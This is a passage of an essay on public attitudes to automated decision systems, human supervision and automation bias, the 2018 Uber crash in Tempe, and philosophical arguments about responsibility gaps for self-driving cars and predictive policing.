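Much of the demand for safety came from people's views of their own driving. The median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. This is more plausible than it sounds, because most drivers can be safer than average. If a tenth of drivers cause half of all accidents, the other nine-tenths each have 44% fewer accidents than average. But Bonnefon and colleagues report that when a second survey asked people to rank themselves against other drivers, at least half placed themselves in the safest quarter, which can't be true of half of all drivers.

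A careful driver can reasonably want a self-driving car that drives at least as safely as she does, but most people seem to overestimate how careful they are. Shariff and colleagues tried to correct this in a third study, but concluded that such biases are hard to overcome.

People also want prediction programs to make fewer mistakes than human experts. In a representative German survey that Bonnefon and colleagues describe, people thought experts were wrong 20–30% of the time when predicting who would default on a loan or reoffend, but they wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. The human error rate is probably higher than they thought, so they were demanding a larger improvement than they realised.

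The American participants had to imagine a self-driving car, because hardly any of them could have ridden in one. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would satisfy many people who once asked for a 75% reduction in accidents, if they believe the figure.

### Whether the aversion survives use

People's opinions of machines in general may be a poor guide to what they do with a particular one. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) showed about 1,000 people in Britain advice on moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Participants said they trusted the same advice less when they were told it came from an AI. Even when they agreed with the advice, they were less confident that they would agree with the adviser next time if it was an AI rather than a human.

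Participants also distrusted advisers, whether human or AI, who recommended killing one person to save several. This held even after Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice. This distrust may help explain the surveys about cars, since people can approve of a sacrifice and still be wary of whoever recommends it.

A later study showed 377 people the answers of four unnamed advisers, at least one of them supposedly an AI. Almost half picked the adviser who always favoured the sacrifice as the most likely to be an AI. They placed the most trust in the adviser who always refused it. A company that programs its cars to minimise deaths may therefore confirm people's suspicion that machines favour such sacrifices.

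Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, looked at what people do when they have to act on such advice. They had 428 participants play drone operators in a simulation. Some had to shoot down a terrorist's drone where it would kill the fewest bystanders, while others delivered gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. They had 30 seconds to choose among options like these:

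| Chance of success | People saved if it works | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 34 | 28 |
| 51% | 87 | 44 |
| 48% | 92 | 44 |

The first option is the most likely to save at least one person, but the other two save more people on average, so no answer is obviously correct. Each participant made four decisions with help from a human expert and four with help from an AI. The expert and the AI gave advice of equal quality, and neither recommended a clearly bad option.

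Participants rated the AI as more capable and the human as more moral. Many thought moral descriptions, such as "sincere" or "has integrity", did not apply to the AI at all. On average, about 121 people said this of each description, compared with 45 for the human expert. They still followed the AI about as often as the human in the first two decisions. In the third they followed the AI 61% of the time and the human 54%, and in the fourth 62% and 57%.

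These differences are modest, but other studies also suggest that people's aversion has a limited effect on what they do. Wolff's University of Regensburg dissertation found no meaningful difference across four studies in how much human and AI advisers changed people's moral decisions. People changed their minds when they found the advice helpful. The participants who preferred GPT-4o's moral advice to the *New York Times* columnist's could often tell which answers a machine had written, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

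Waymo's half a million weekly trips are similar evidence on a larger scale. But those passengers chose to ride, so we can learn little from their trips about people who avoid the cars, and nothing about cyclists and pedestrians.

Acceptance can also fade quickly after a mistake. In earlier research that Myers and Everett cite, people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. The AI in the drone simulation never made an obvious mistake, so the experiment did not test how participants would react to one. A passenger whose robotaxi drives into a construction zone might give up on robotaxis sooner than she would give up on taxis if a human driver made the same mistake.

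### People who expect unfair treatment

People who expect prejudice from human decision-makers have a reason to prefer machines. In their 2024 review, Bonnefon and colleagues point to growing evidence that groups who feel at risk of biased human decisions may be the least averse to letting machines decide.

This evidence is not specific to policing, and it may not show that the residents whom police stop most often would welcome a crime-prediction program. Someone who expects prejudice from officers might like a program that replaced their judgement, but a crime map still leaves officers to decide whom to stop. The map may also be based on records that the same police force produced. A resident who supported the program could easily change her mind after learning this.

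Bonnefon and colleagues see a conflict. It is right to trust people about their own experience of discrimination, but those people may not know enough about an algorithm to judge whether it would treat them better.

The review also reports that people feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they suspect the person meant to. A police force that replaced officers' prejudiced choices with an equally prejudiced program might therefore receive fewer complaints without making fewer unfair stops. Complaints would then be a bad measure of the program's fairness.

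In one study in the review, people thought an algorithm that helps decide on bail should have equal false positive rates across groups rather than equal accuracy. This view is close to ProPublica's position in the argument about COMPAS.

### What acceptance can establish

Public attitudes are good evidence of whether people will use self-driving cars, which can't save lives if people refuse to ride in them. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that a government needs to know what people object to, whether it wants to change the cars or persuade people to accept them.

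Public attitudes also matter to legitimacy, an authority's right to impose a system on people. This is more pressing for policing because residents can't individually opt out. Bonnefon and colleagues note that Americans can reject court algorithms by electing judges who promise not to use them. Voters could put similar pressure on a mayor who oversees the police.

But a majority can approve a program whose burdens fall on someone else. If 5% of a city's residents live in the areas a program ranks highest, the program could have 95% support even if everyone in those areas opposed it. Pollsters asking about predictive policing should therefore report the views of heavily policed residents separately. These residents may also disagree with each other, since some want more patrols.

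Public acceptance is much weaker evidence that a system deserves trust than a crash comparison or a police trial, because people's ratings can depend more on luck than on a track record. In Bigman and Gray's experiments, raising a decision-maker's success rate from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on its acceptability unless participants could compare it with another decision-maker. But participants rated the same decision to launch a drone strike at 3.08 if it killed a terrorist and 2.37 if it killed four children instead.

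People's opinions of a system would be more useful if they knew how it would affect them. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend interactive simulations to show them. Before adopting a crime-prediction program, for example, a city could show residents how often the program would have sent officers to their street over the past year, and how many of the crimes it predicted there were later reported.

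## Human supervisors and misplaced blame

In Bigman and Gray's surgery study, most people wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice. Many governments prefer the same arrangement. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. The human supervisor has to catch the machine's mistakes and take responsibility for any that get through. But people are often bad at catching them, so it is not always fair to hold the supervisor responsible.

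### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. As *Meaningful human control* (2021) recounts, many writers agreed that people should keep control of such systems but disagreed about what would make the control meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) states roughly as follows:

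- Tracking: the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

Tracking depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a car stops at a crossing where a child is waiting. If it would have driven on had the crossing been empty, it is responding to the child. If it stops there every time because of an error in its map, it isn't responding to the child, although the child is just as safe.

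A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test car, ready to take over if the software fails. When the software doesn't recognise a pedestrian, the car and driver together can still meet the tracking condition if the driver notices her and brakes in time. Tracing requires someone who understood the software's weaknesses and could have acted on them. That person may be the driver, but if the driver is not at fault, responsibility may move to designers who failed to understand their own system, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025).

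Tracking requires a police risk map to change when the reasons for patrolling change. A map that keeps sending an officer to last year's streets after burglars have moved to another district fails this condition. Tracing requires that someone, whether the officer, her commander or an analyst, knows which records produced the map's ranking and can defend acting on it. Avon and Somerset's models would probably fail the tracing condition, since even the auditors couldn't find out which variables the models used.

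A system can also respond to someone's immediate reasons but fail her more distant ones. A map might send patrols where a commander asked and still defeat her wider aim of treating residents fairly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes an argument that the system must respond to good reasons, not just to whatever motivates its user. Without this requirement, a program that reproduced a prejudiced officer's choices would count as being under meaningful control.

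Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A level 4 car could meet both with nobody at the wheel, and adding a safety driver doesn't ensure that a car meets either one. Whether it helps to put a person in charge depends on how well people supervise machines.

### How well people supervise

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

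Some of this may be deference to advice in general. In another experiment in the same paper, all the advice came from people, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Bad advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had.

Supervisors also do worse when disagreeing with the machine takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. A police officer who must write a justification for ignoring a predictive policing map, but not for following it, has the same incentive to let mistakes stand.

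The effect isn't always large. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants answered before seeing any advice, and in each group they switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in fewer than 10% of cases. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, although the task was also very different from reading mammograms. A police force could try the same precaution by having commanders choose patrol areas before they open the map.

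Governments have mostly relied on supervision without testing it. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He finds two flaws:

1. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them.
2. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to the junior staff who use them.

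Green would still allow government algorithms and human oversight, but he would first require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned supervision works, and obtain public approval. For a crime map, a police force might gather this evidence by giving officers some deliberately wrong maps and counting how many they catch. The test would take time and money, but without it a force has little basis for promising residents that its officers will catch the program's errors.

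### What police officers do with advice

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just like I thought*, tested how 124 Dutch police officers responded to recommendations from a mock AI system. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, they chose between two positions from which to help seal off the area, and the system recommended one. Earlier interviews had established which position officers would favour by instinct. For example, officers expected cash machine robbers to escape by motorway, so a position near the motorway matched their judgement. Some recommendations came with a short explanation.

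Across 294 responses, officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged about 5.3 for matching advice, 4.7 for contrary advice without an explanation and 5.0 for contrary advice with one. The explanations made no statistically significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI advice that confirms what they already thought, and do not trust it blindly. Their data support a milder claim. Even contrary advice scored above the midpoint of the scale, so officers were hardly dismissing it. The researchers also didn't score either place as correct, so the experiment can't show whether officers would notice a real mistake.

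The result still gives reason to doubt that officers and software will correct each other. If a program keeps sending patrols to an area that officers already regard as trouble, its advice will look sensible to them. If designers remove the program's bias toward that area, the new advice will look wrong to officers, and they may ignore it.

Better explanations may not help much either. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested how retired police officers and members of the public responded to written, visual and combined explanations of predictive policing advice. The combined explanations made the retired officers trust the advice more, but their decisions didn't improve.

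The radiologists followed advice they should have rejected, while the Dutch officers were wary of advice that went against their instincts. Selten and colleagues suggest that automation bias develops mainly where people have long worked with highly reliable systems, whereas AI is fairly new to front-line policing. If so, officers may become worse supervisors as the software improves. Safety drivers have the same problem, because they have little reason to keep watching when nothing goes wrong for long stretches.

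### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software was travelling at about 45 mph along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how the software interpreted Herzberg as she crossed:

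| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
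| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where Herzberg had been and treated her as a new object. When it kept a classification long enough to predict her path, it calculated that she was moving along the road like a vehicle, when she was walking across it. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

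The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms and to let the driver take over, but the car did not warn the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

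The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. It would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency.

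Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

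Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Its test cars used to carry two people, but in late 2017 it removed the second, partly to run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare.

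The car and driver together failed the tracking condition, since neither responded to Herzberg in time. The tracing condition is harder to assess. Vasquez had trained in the software's limitations, and Uber's engineers knew that it relied on the driver in an emergency. But Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and the NTSB concluded that it had not adequately recognised the risk that drivers would stop paying attention. People at Uber understood parts of the system, but apparently nobody was responsible for checking whether the software and a bored driver would be safe together.

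### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of safeguards against inattention as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB leaves blame to prosecutors, who decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

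*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automation and their media coverage. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes in its account of Elish's work that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

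One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They received much of the blame, although years of relying on automation had left them with little practice at doing so.

Vasquez fits this pattern less well, because she had control and didn't use it. She broke a rule she knew about, and watching the road would probably have saved Herzberg's life. She was not a scapegoat in the sense of being punished for something she could not have prevented.

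But Vasquez's fault doesn't reduce Uber's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban in the 11 months before the crash, even though it rarely checked. Replacing Vasquez with a more careful driver might have saved Herzberg, but sooner or later another driver would probably have been looking away when the software failed.

The changes Uber made after the crash would have protected pedestrians from all its inattentive drivers. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's movement history even when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, this software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Prosecuting a driver may deter others from watching television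 at the wheel, but it doesn't fix the software or keep drivers' attention from wandering.

Uber faced some consequences. Arizona suspended its testing, and the company closed its Tempe operation that May. The prosecutors' decision also doesn't prove that Uber did nothing wrong, since a company can be careless without committing a provable crime. The crumple zone therefore describes well how the criminal law treated the crash, but it is a poor reason to excuse Vasquez. The next section covers the separate philosophical question of whether such cases ever leave blame that nobody deserves.

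Police officers can end up in the same position. Selten and colleagues cite research finding that Dutch police treated their predictive policing system as a "helping hand", while German officers using a similar system found it harder to depart from the recommendations. If an officer is free to ignore the program's map and still stops someone without good reason, she deserves most of the blame. If her superiors reprimand officers who ignore the map, they share the blame, even if the rules say that she made the final decision. A force that wants to show its officers have real discretion could publish how often they overrule the program and what happens to them when they do.

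### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that the public's first reaction will often be to blame the human. In studies that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2020 (an early version appeared in 2018 as *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*), participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. In some cars the person drove and the machine could intervene, and in others the roles were reversed. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human driver.

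Blaming the driver more than the machine is partly reasonable, because a person can understand a duty to watch the road and a machine can't. The danger is that blaming the machine less also benefits its manufacturer. Awad and colleagues warn that people may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, so leaving safety standards to juries could fail. Juries do sometimes hold the manufacturer responsible, as in the 2025 Benavides case, where a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible but put more of the blame on the driver.

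People's weaker outrage at discrimination by a machine can also benefit the company that uses the machine. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies about companies that had discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. The company had still chosen the algorithm and could have tested it, even if participants were right to think that the algorithm wasn't prejudiced.

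Delegation can also change how people behave before anything goes wrong. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people report die rolls, paying them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting a general goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, more than 80% cheated. Cheating was much less common when they had to give the machine explicit rules. Setting a vague goal apparently let people profit from a lie without having to tell the machine to lie.

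The sums were small and nobody got hurt, so the numbers may not apply to transport companies or police forces. But managers in both can set goals of this kind. A robotaxi manager can ask for shorter trips without telling anyone to pass cyclists more closely, and a police chief can ask for more arrests without naming a neighbourhood. If they had to write down what the system may not do to reach the goal, they would find it harder to let a driver or a patrol officer take the blame.

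## The responsibility gap

Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel in Tempe, so there was at least one person to blame for Elaine Herzberg's death. A level 4 car has no driver. If one kills somebody because of an error its engineers had no reason to expect, perhaps nobody deserves blame, even if the victim's family feel sure somebody does. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) defines a responsibility gap as a case where people feel strongly that someone should bear a certain amount of responsibility, but the usual theories cannot assign that much to anyone. A storm that wrecks a house despite every reasonable precaution leaves no gap, because on reflection people don't expect anyone to answer for it. The dispute is partly about whether a death caused by a learning machine is more like a death caused by careless driving or like the storm damage.

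### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) named the problem. Matthias begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and anyone who uses it as specified takes over control of it and responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

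This arrangement works less well for machines that learn. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose later routes. One day it drives into a hole. The operator never told it to drive there. The programmer can say that the learning method was appropriate and free of mistakes, and that the rover acted on facts it had gathered on Mars.

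The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some of the things a learning machine does, neither its makers nor its users have that control and foresight.
3. The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.
4. Therefore some harms have nobody to blame.

Matthias mostly assumes the third premise and concentrates on the second. The author of a conventional program can read every line and find the faulty one, but engineers can only test a neural network from outside. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias describes lifts in a ninety-floor building that adapt to a week-long conference on the 34th floor and have to adapt again when it ends. Engineers who test the lifts on Monday may therefore learn little about how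 the lifts will behave on Friday.

Robotaxis fit this description only in part. Waymo reviews each new version of its software before release, so its engineers can test the version passengers will use. But the cars still encounter situations that the tests didn't cover. The second premise is therefore weaker for a robotaxi than for the rover, but it isn't plainly false.

Matthias did not want to ban learning machines, which he thought society could no longer do without. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons, pointing out that a human soldier who did the same harm would face a war crimes charge. According to Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Sparrow held that armies should not use these weapons, because fighting with weapons for which nobody is responsible would undermine the principles of just war.

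John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016. People who suffer a serious wrong often want to see someone punished, and a robot can't satisfy that wish. They may then look for a scapegoat, which is one way a safety driver can end up in a moral crumple zone. Compensation may not help, because a family can receive a large payment and still want someone to go to prison.

### Four kinds of gap

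*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four problems. The table applies the paper's distinctions to cars and crime forecasts.

| Gap | What is missing | Driverless car | Crime forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could have predicted the crash | Many people each contributed a little to a wrongful stop |
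| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | An engineer cannot tell a family why the car failed to brake | An officer cannot tell a man why she came to his street |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A regulator cannot say why it approved the car | A contractor keeps the police force's forecasting method secret |
| Active responsibility | People who see a duty to prevent harm and can act on it | An engineer assumes that safety is another team's job | An analyst thinks only about accuracy |

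A machine that doesn't learn can also cause any of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American states that used digital systems to allocate welfare benefits, where private contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. A large bureaucracy that uses paper forms can also leave mistakes unexplained.

Da Silva worries that giving four problems one name will confuse people about how to solve them. If engineers work out why a car failed to brake, they can satisfy a regulator without finding anyone who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci might reply that this is why they drew the distinctions. They complain that people often offer a technical or legal fix for one gap as though it dealt with the rest. Either way, someone who says that a new rule "closes the responsibility gap" ought to specify which of the four gaps they mean.

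The philosophical argument has mostly been about culpability, and the objections below are objections to Matthias's premises about it.

### Whether foresight is missing

A company can know that some of its self-driving cars will crash without foreseeing any particular crash. If its cars drive 200 million miles a year and kill one person per 100 million miles, it should expect about two deaths a year. It can't predict when or where they will happen, but it chose to put the cars on the road.

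Matthias anticipated this reply. He accepted that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling lifts without adequate warning of their dangers, but distinguished this from responsibility for a particular failure. He also wrote that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, doesn't settle who is responsible when one of them goes wrong. This is true, but someone can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing exactly whom it will harm, like a man who throws bricks off a roof.

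In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) use the example of a drunk driver. By the time he crashes he may be too drunk to control the car, but he is still to blame because he chose to get in. They distinguish operators, who take part directly in what a system does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A self-driving car has no operator. If it crashes because its engineers were negligent a year earlier, the engineers are indirectly to blame. Anyone who deliberately uses a machine to do something wrong in the hope of escaping blame is also indirectly to blame, because arranging this is itself wrong.

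If everybody did take reasonable care, the accident is like one in which the sun dazzles a sober, attentive driver. The result may be terrible, but nobody deserves blame for it. The two cases pose a dilemma for Matthias. Either the risk was unreasonable, in which case whoever imposed it is to blame, or it was reasonable, in which case nobody deserves blame and there is no responsibility gap.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a similar case in 2016, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise. People accept that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody was at fault. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI, as long as it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person to a minimum and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but people still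 disagree about what reasonable care means for a machine whose behaviour comes from training and the work of several companies.

They are right that the standard is unsettled. Until someone settles it, a court or a grieving family may be unable to tell whether anyone is to blame for a crash. That uncertainty is a different problem from a responsibility gap, in which blame is warranted yet no one can rightly bear it. Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by deciding, for example, which rare situations a company must test.

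Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a bolder argument as well, that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself:

1. In a gap, blame is fitting for what a machine did, but nobody can properly blame any human being for it.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it to someone.
3. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
4. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to assign it, and there is no gap.

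The third step is doubtful. A man who has lost all his money still seems to have a reason to repay the friend who lent him some of it. The argument also works only against gaps as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define them. Da Silva defines a gap as lying between what people strongly feel and what the theories support. Such a gap involves no contradiction, since the feeling could be mistaken. The dilemma is the better objection, because it gives people a reason to reconsider the feeling.

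### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people have misdescribed a real problem as a responsibility gap, when it is a lack of control. A machine has a control gap if it has less control than it would need to behave as though it responded properly to moral reasons. In practice, this means it exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, because people can forgive a weakness that every human driver shares without forgiving it in software.

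A control gap can exist before anyone is hurt. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026 without injuring anyone, so there was no harm to blame on anybody, but the cars had too little control for that setting. On this account, the company had a duty to fix this whether or not a crash ever happened.

People can close a control gap in four ways. They can make the machine a moral agent, which nobody knows how to do for a car. They can give human operators meaningful control over the machine. They can add safety barriers, such as a separate system that brakes when the main one doesn't. Or they can restrict where and how the machine operates, as California did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

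This is more useful to an engineer than a theory of blame because it identifies what to fix. It is less helpful after a death, because whether a control gap existed depends on how much risk was acceptable. That standard is unsettled, which also made the earlier dilemma hard to apply.

Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The word "epistemic" highlights a distinction the debate often blurs, between cases where a complicated system makes it very hard to find out who is to blame and cases where nobody is to blame. Better records would help identify who is at fault, but not if everyone behaved properly.

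### Whether the machine or the company can take the blame

The third premise, that a machine is not a fit target for blame, can be used to argue against the idea of a gap. Danaher describes Daniel Tigard's argument that if no machine can deserve blame, and nobody can trace the harm to a person who does, then it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some machines may be able to bear some kinds of responsibility.

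Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the demand feels so strong because Sparrow's argument invites people to picture a human soldier committing the same act and ask how much blame he would deserve. They call this the anthropomorphic mistake. A machine that doesn't understand moral reasons is better compared to a small child. When a toddler breaks something, people don't look for the blame an adult would have deserved, though they may well ask who left the toddler alone with it.

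Christian List compares AI systems to companies and other group agents, which can also create responsibility gaps. Da Silva describes an example used by Philip Pettit. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people drowned. An official inquiry found that the ferry company was extremely sloppy about checking and management, but the courts found no individual enough at fault to justify a penalty that seemed to fit the disaster. Pettit proposes holding the company itself responsible.

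A group can also decide something that none of its members wants. Suppose a committee of three will cut pay to fund safety equipment if a majority agrees on each of three points: the danger is serious, the equipment works, and staff can afford the cut. Each member rejects a different point and therefore opposes the cut. But every point passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes ahead. If an employee asks who is to blame, each member can truthfully say that they opposed it.

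List would keep AI systems out of high-stakes settings unless either the systems themselves or the people who legally represent them can answer for what the systems do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a representative provides someone to hold responsible but doesn't make the machine safer. Da Silva adds that an AI system that can't hold money can't compensate anyone.

The comparison with groups helps more if people apply it to the company rather than the car. A robotaxi company has managers who can understand a moral reason, change a policy, apologise and pay compensation. If its procedures were as sloppy as the ferry company's, people can blame the company for a death even if no single engineer did anything very bad. They can do this without deciding whether the car is an agent. But if the company took proper care, it doesn't deserve blame either, so the comparison doesn't help.

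### Many hands

The ferry is an example of a much older difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the parties who might shape one drive in a partly automated car, including the driver, the carmaker, two software suppliers, other drivers whose trips supplied data, a standards agency, the traffic authority and the body that licensed the driver.

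Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that AI doesn't create a new responsibility problem beyond those of many hands and collective agency. If responsibility belongs to individuals, an AI responsibility gap is another case of the problem of many hands. If it doesn't, we have to accept that a collective can be responsible, which returns us to the problem of collective agency. Goetze's *Mind the Gap* lends some support to the first point by listing the dilution of agency within large design teams as one cause.

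However, the responsibility gap isn't only a problem of dividing responsibility among many people. Suppose an inventor working alone builds a robot pet in her garage. Like a robot in one of Matthias's examples, it discovers that galloping saves battery power. It then knocks down a child. Although no one else built the robot, Matthias can still ask whether she could have foreseen the galloping. What she should have foreseen is a separate question from how to divide responsibility among a hundred people, even if a large company usually faces both at once.

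Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, distinguish diffusion of responsibility from a responsibility gap, both of which can arise when several agents contribute to an outcome. They define someone as responsible for an outcome if she had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Suppose fish die only if two factories both pollute a river. If both do, either could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. This is diffusion, and it lets each factory blame the other. Now suppose a prisoner on death row can be spared only if a clemency board and a governor both agree, and both refuse. Neither could have spared him alone, so by this definition neither is responsible for his death, and there is a responsibility gap.

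The definition identifies who could have prevented an outcome, which isn't always who deserves blame. In another of their examples, a man brakes at a yellow light and a lorry too heavy to stop in time hits him from behind. The definition makes him responsible, because he could have driven on, but not the lorry driver. Few people would blame him. The distinction between gap and diffusion is still useful because the remedies differ. Diffusion requires someone to sort out who did what, while a gap requires giving somebody the power to prevent the harm.

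In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks that AI tends to produce too much responsibility, rather than too little as philosophers usually assume. This view fits many ordinary failures better than the idea of a gap does. In Tempe, for example, Vasquez could have watched the road, and Uber could have kept a second person in the car or checked its recordings. Even when several parties are responsible, a victim's family may still get nothing if each can blame the others.

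### Whether a gap would be bad

Some philosophers accept the gap but deny that it is new or troubling. One argument is that people are responsible only for what goes on within them, such as their choices and their carelessness, and never for the consequences. Suppose two engineers skip the same safety test, and only one of their cars kills someone. On this view, they deserve equal blame for skipping the test, and neither is responsible for the death. If nobody was ever responsible for such outcomes, AI can't have made things worse. But the argument also implies that a drunk driver who kills a child is no more to blame than one who gets home safely, so it is unlikely to reassure anyone who rejects that conclusion.

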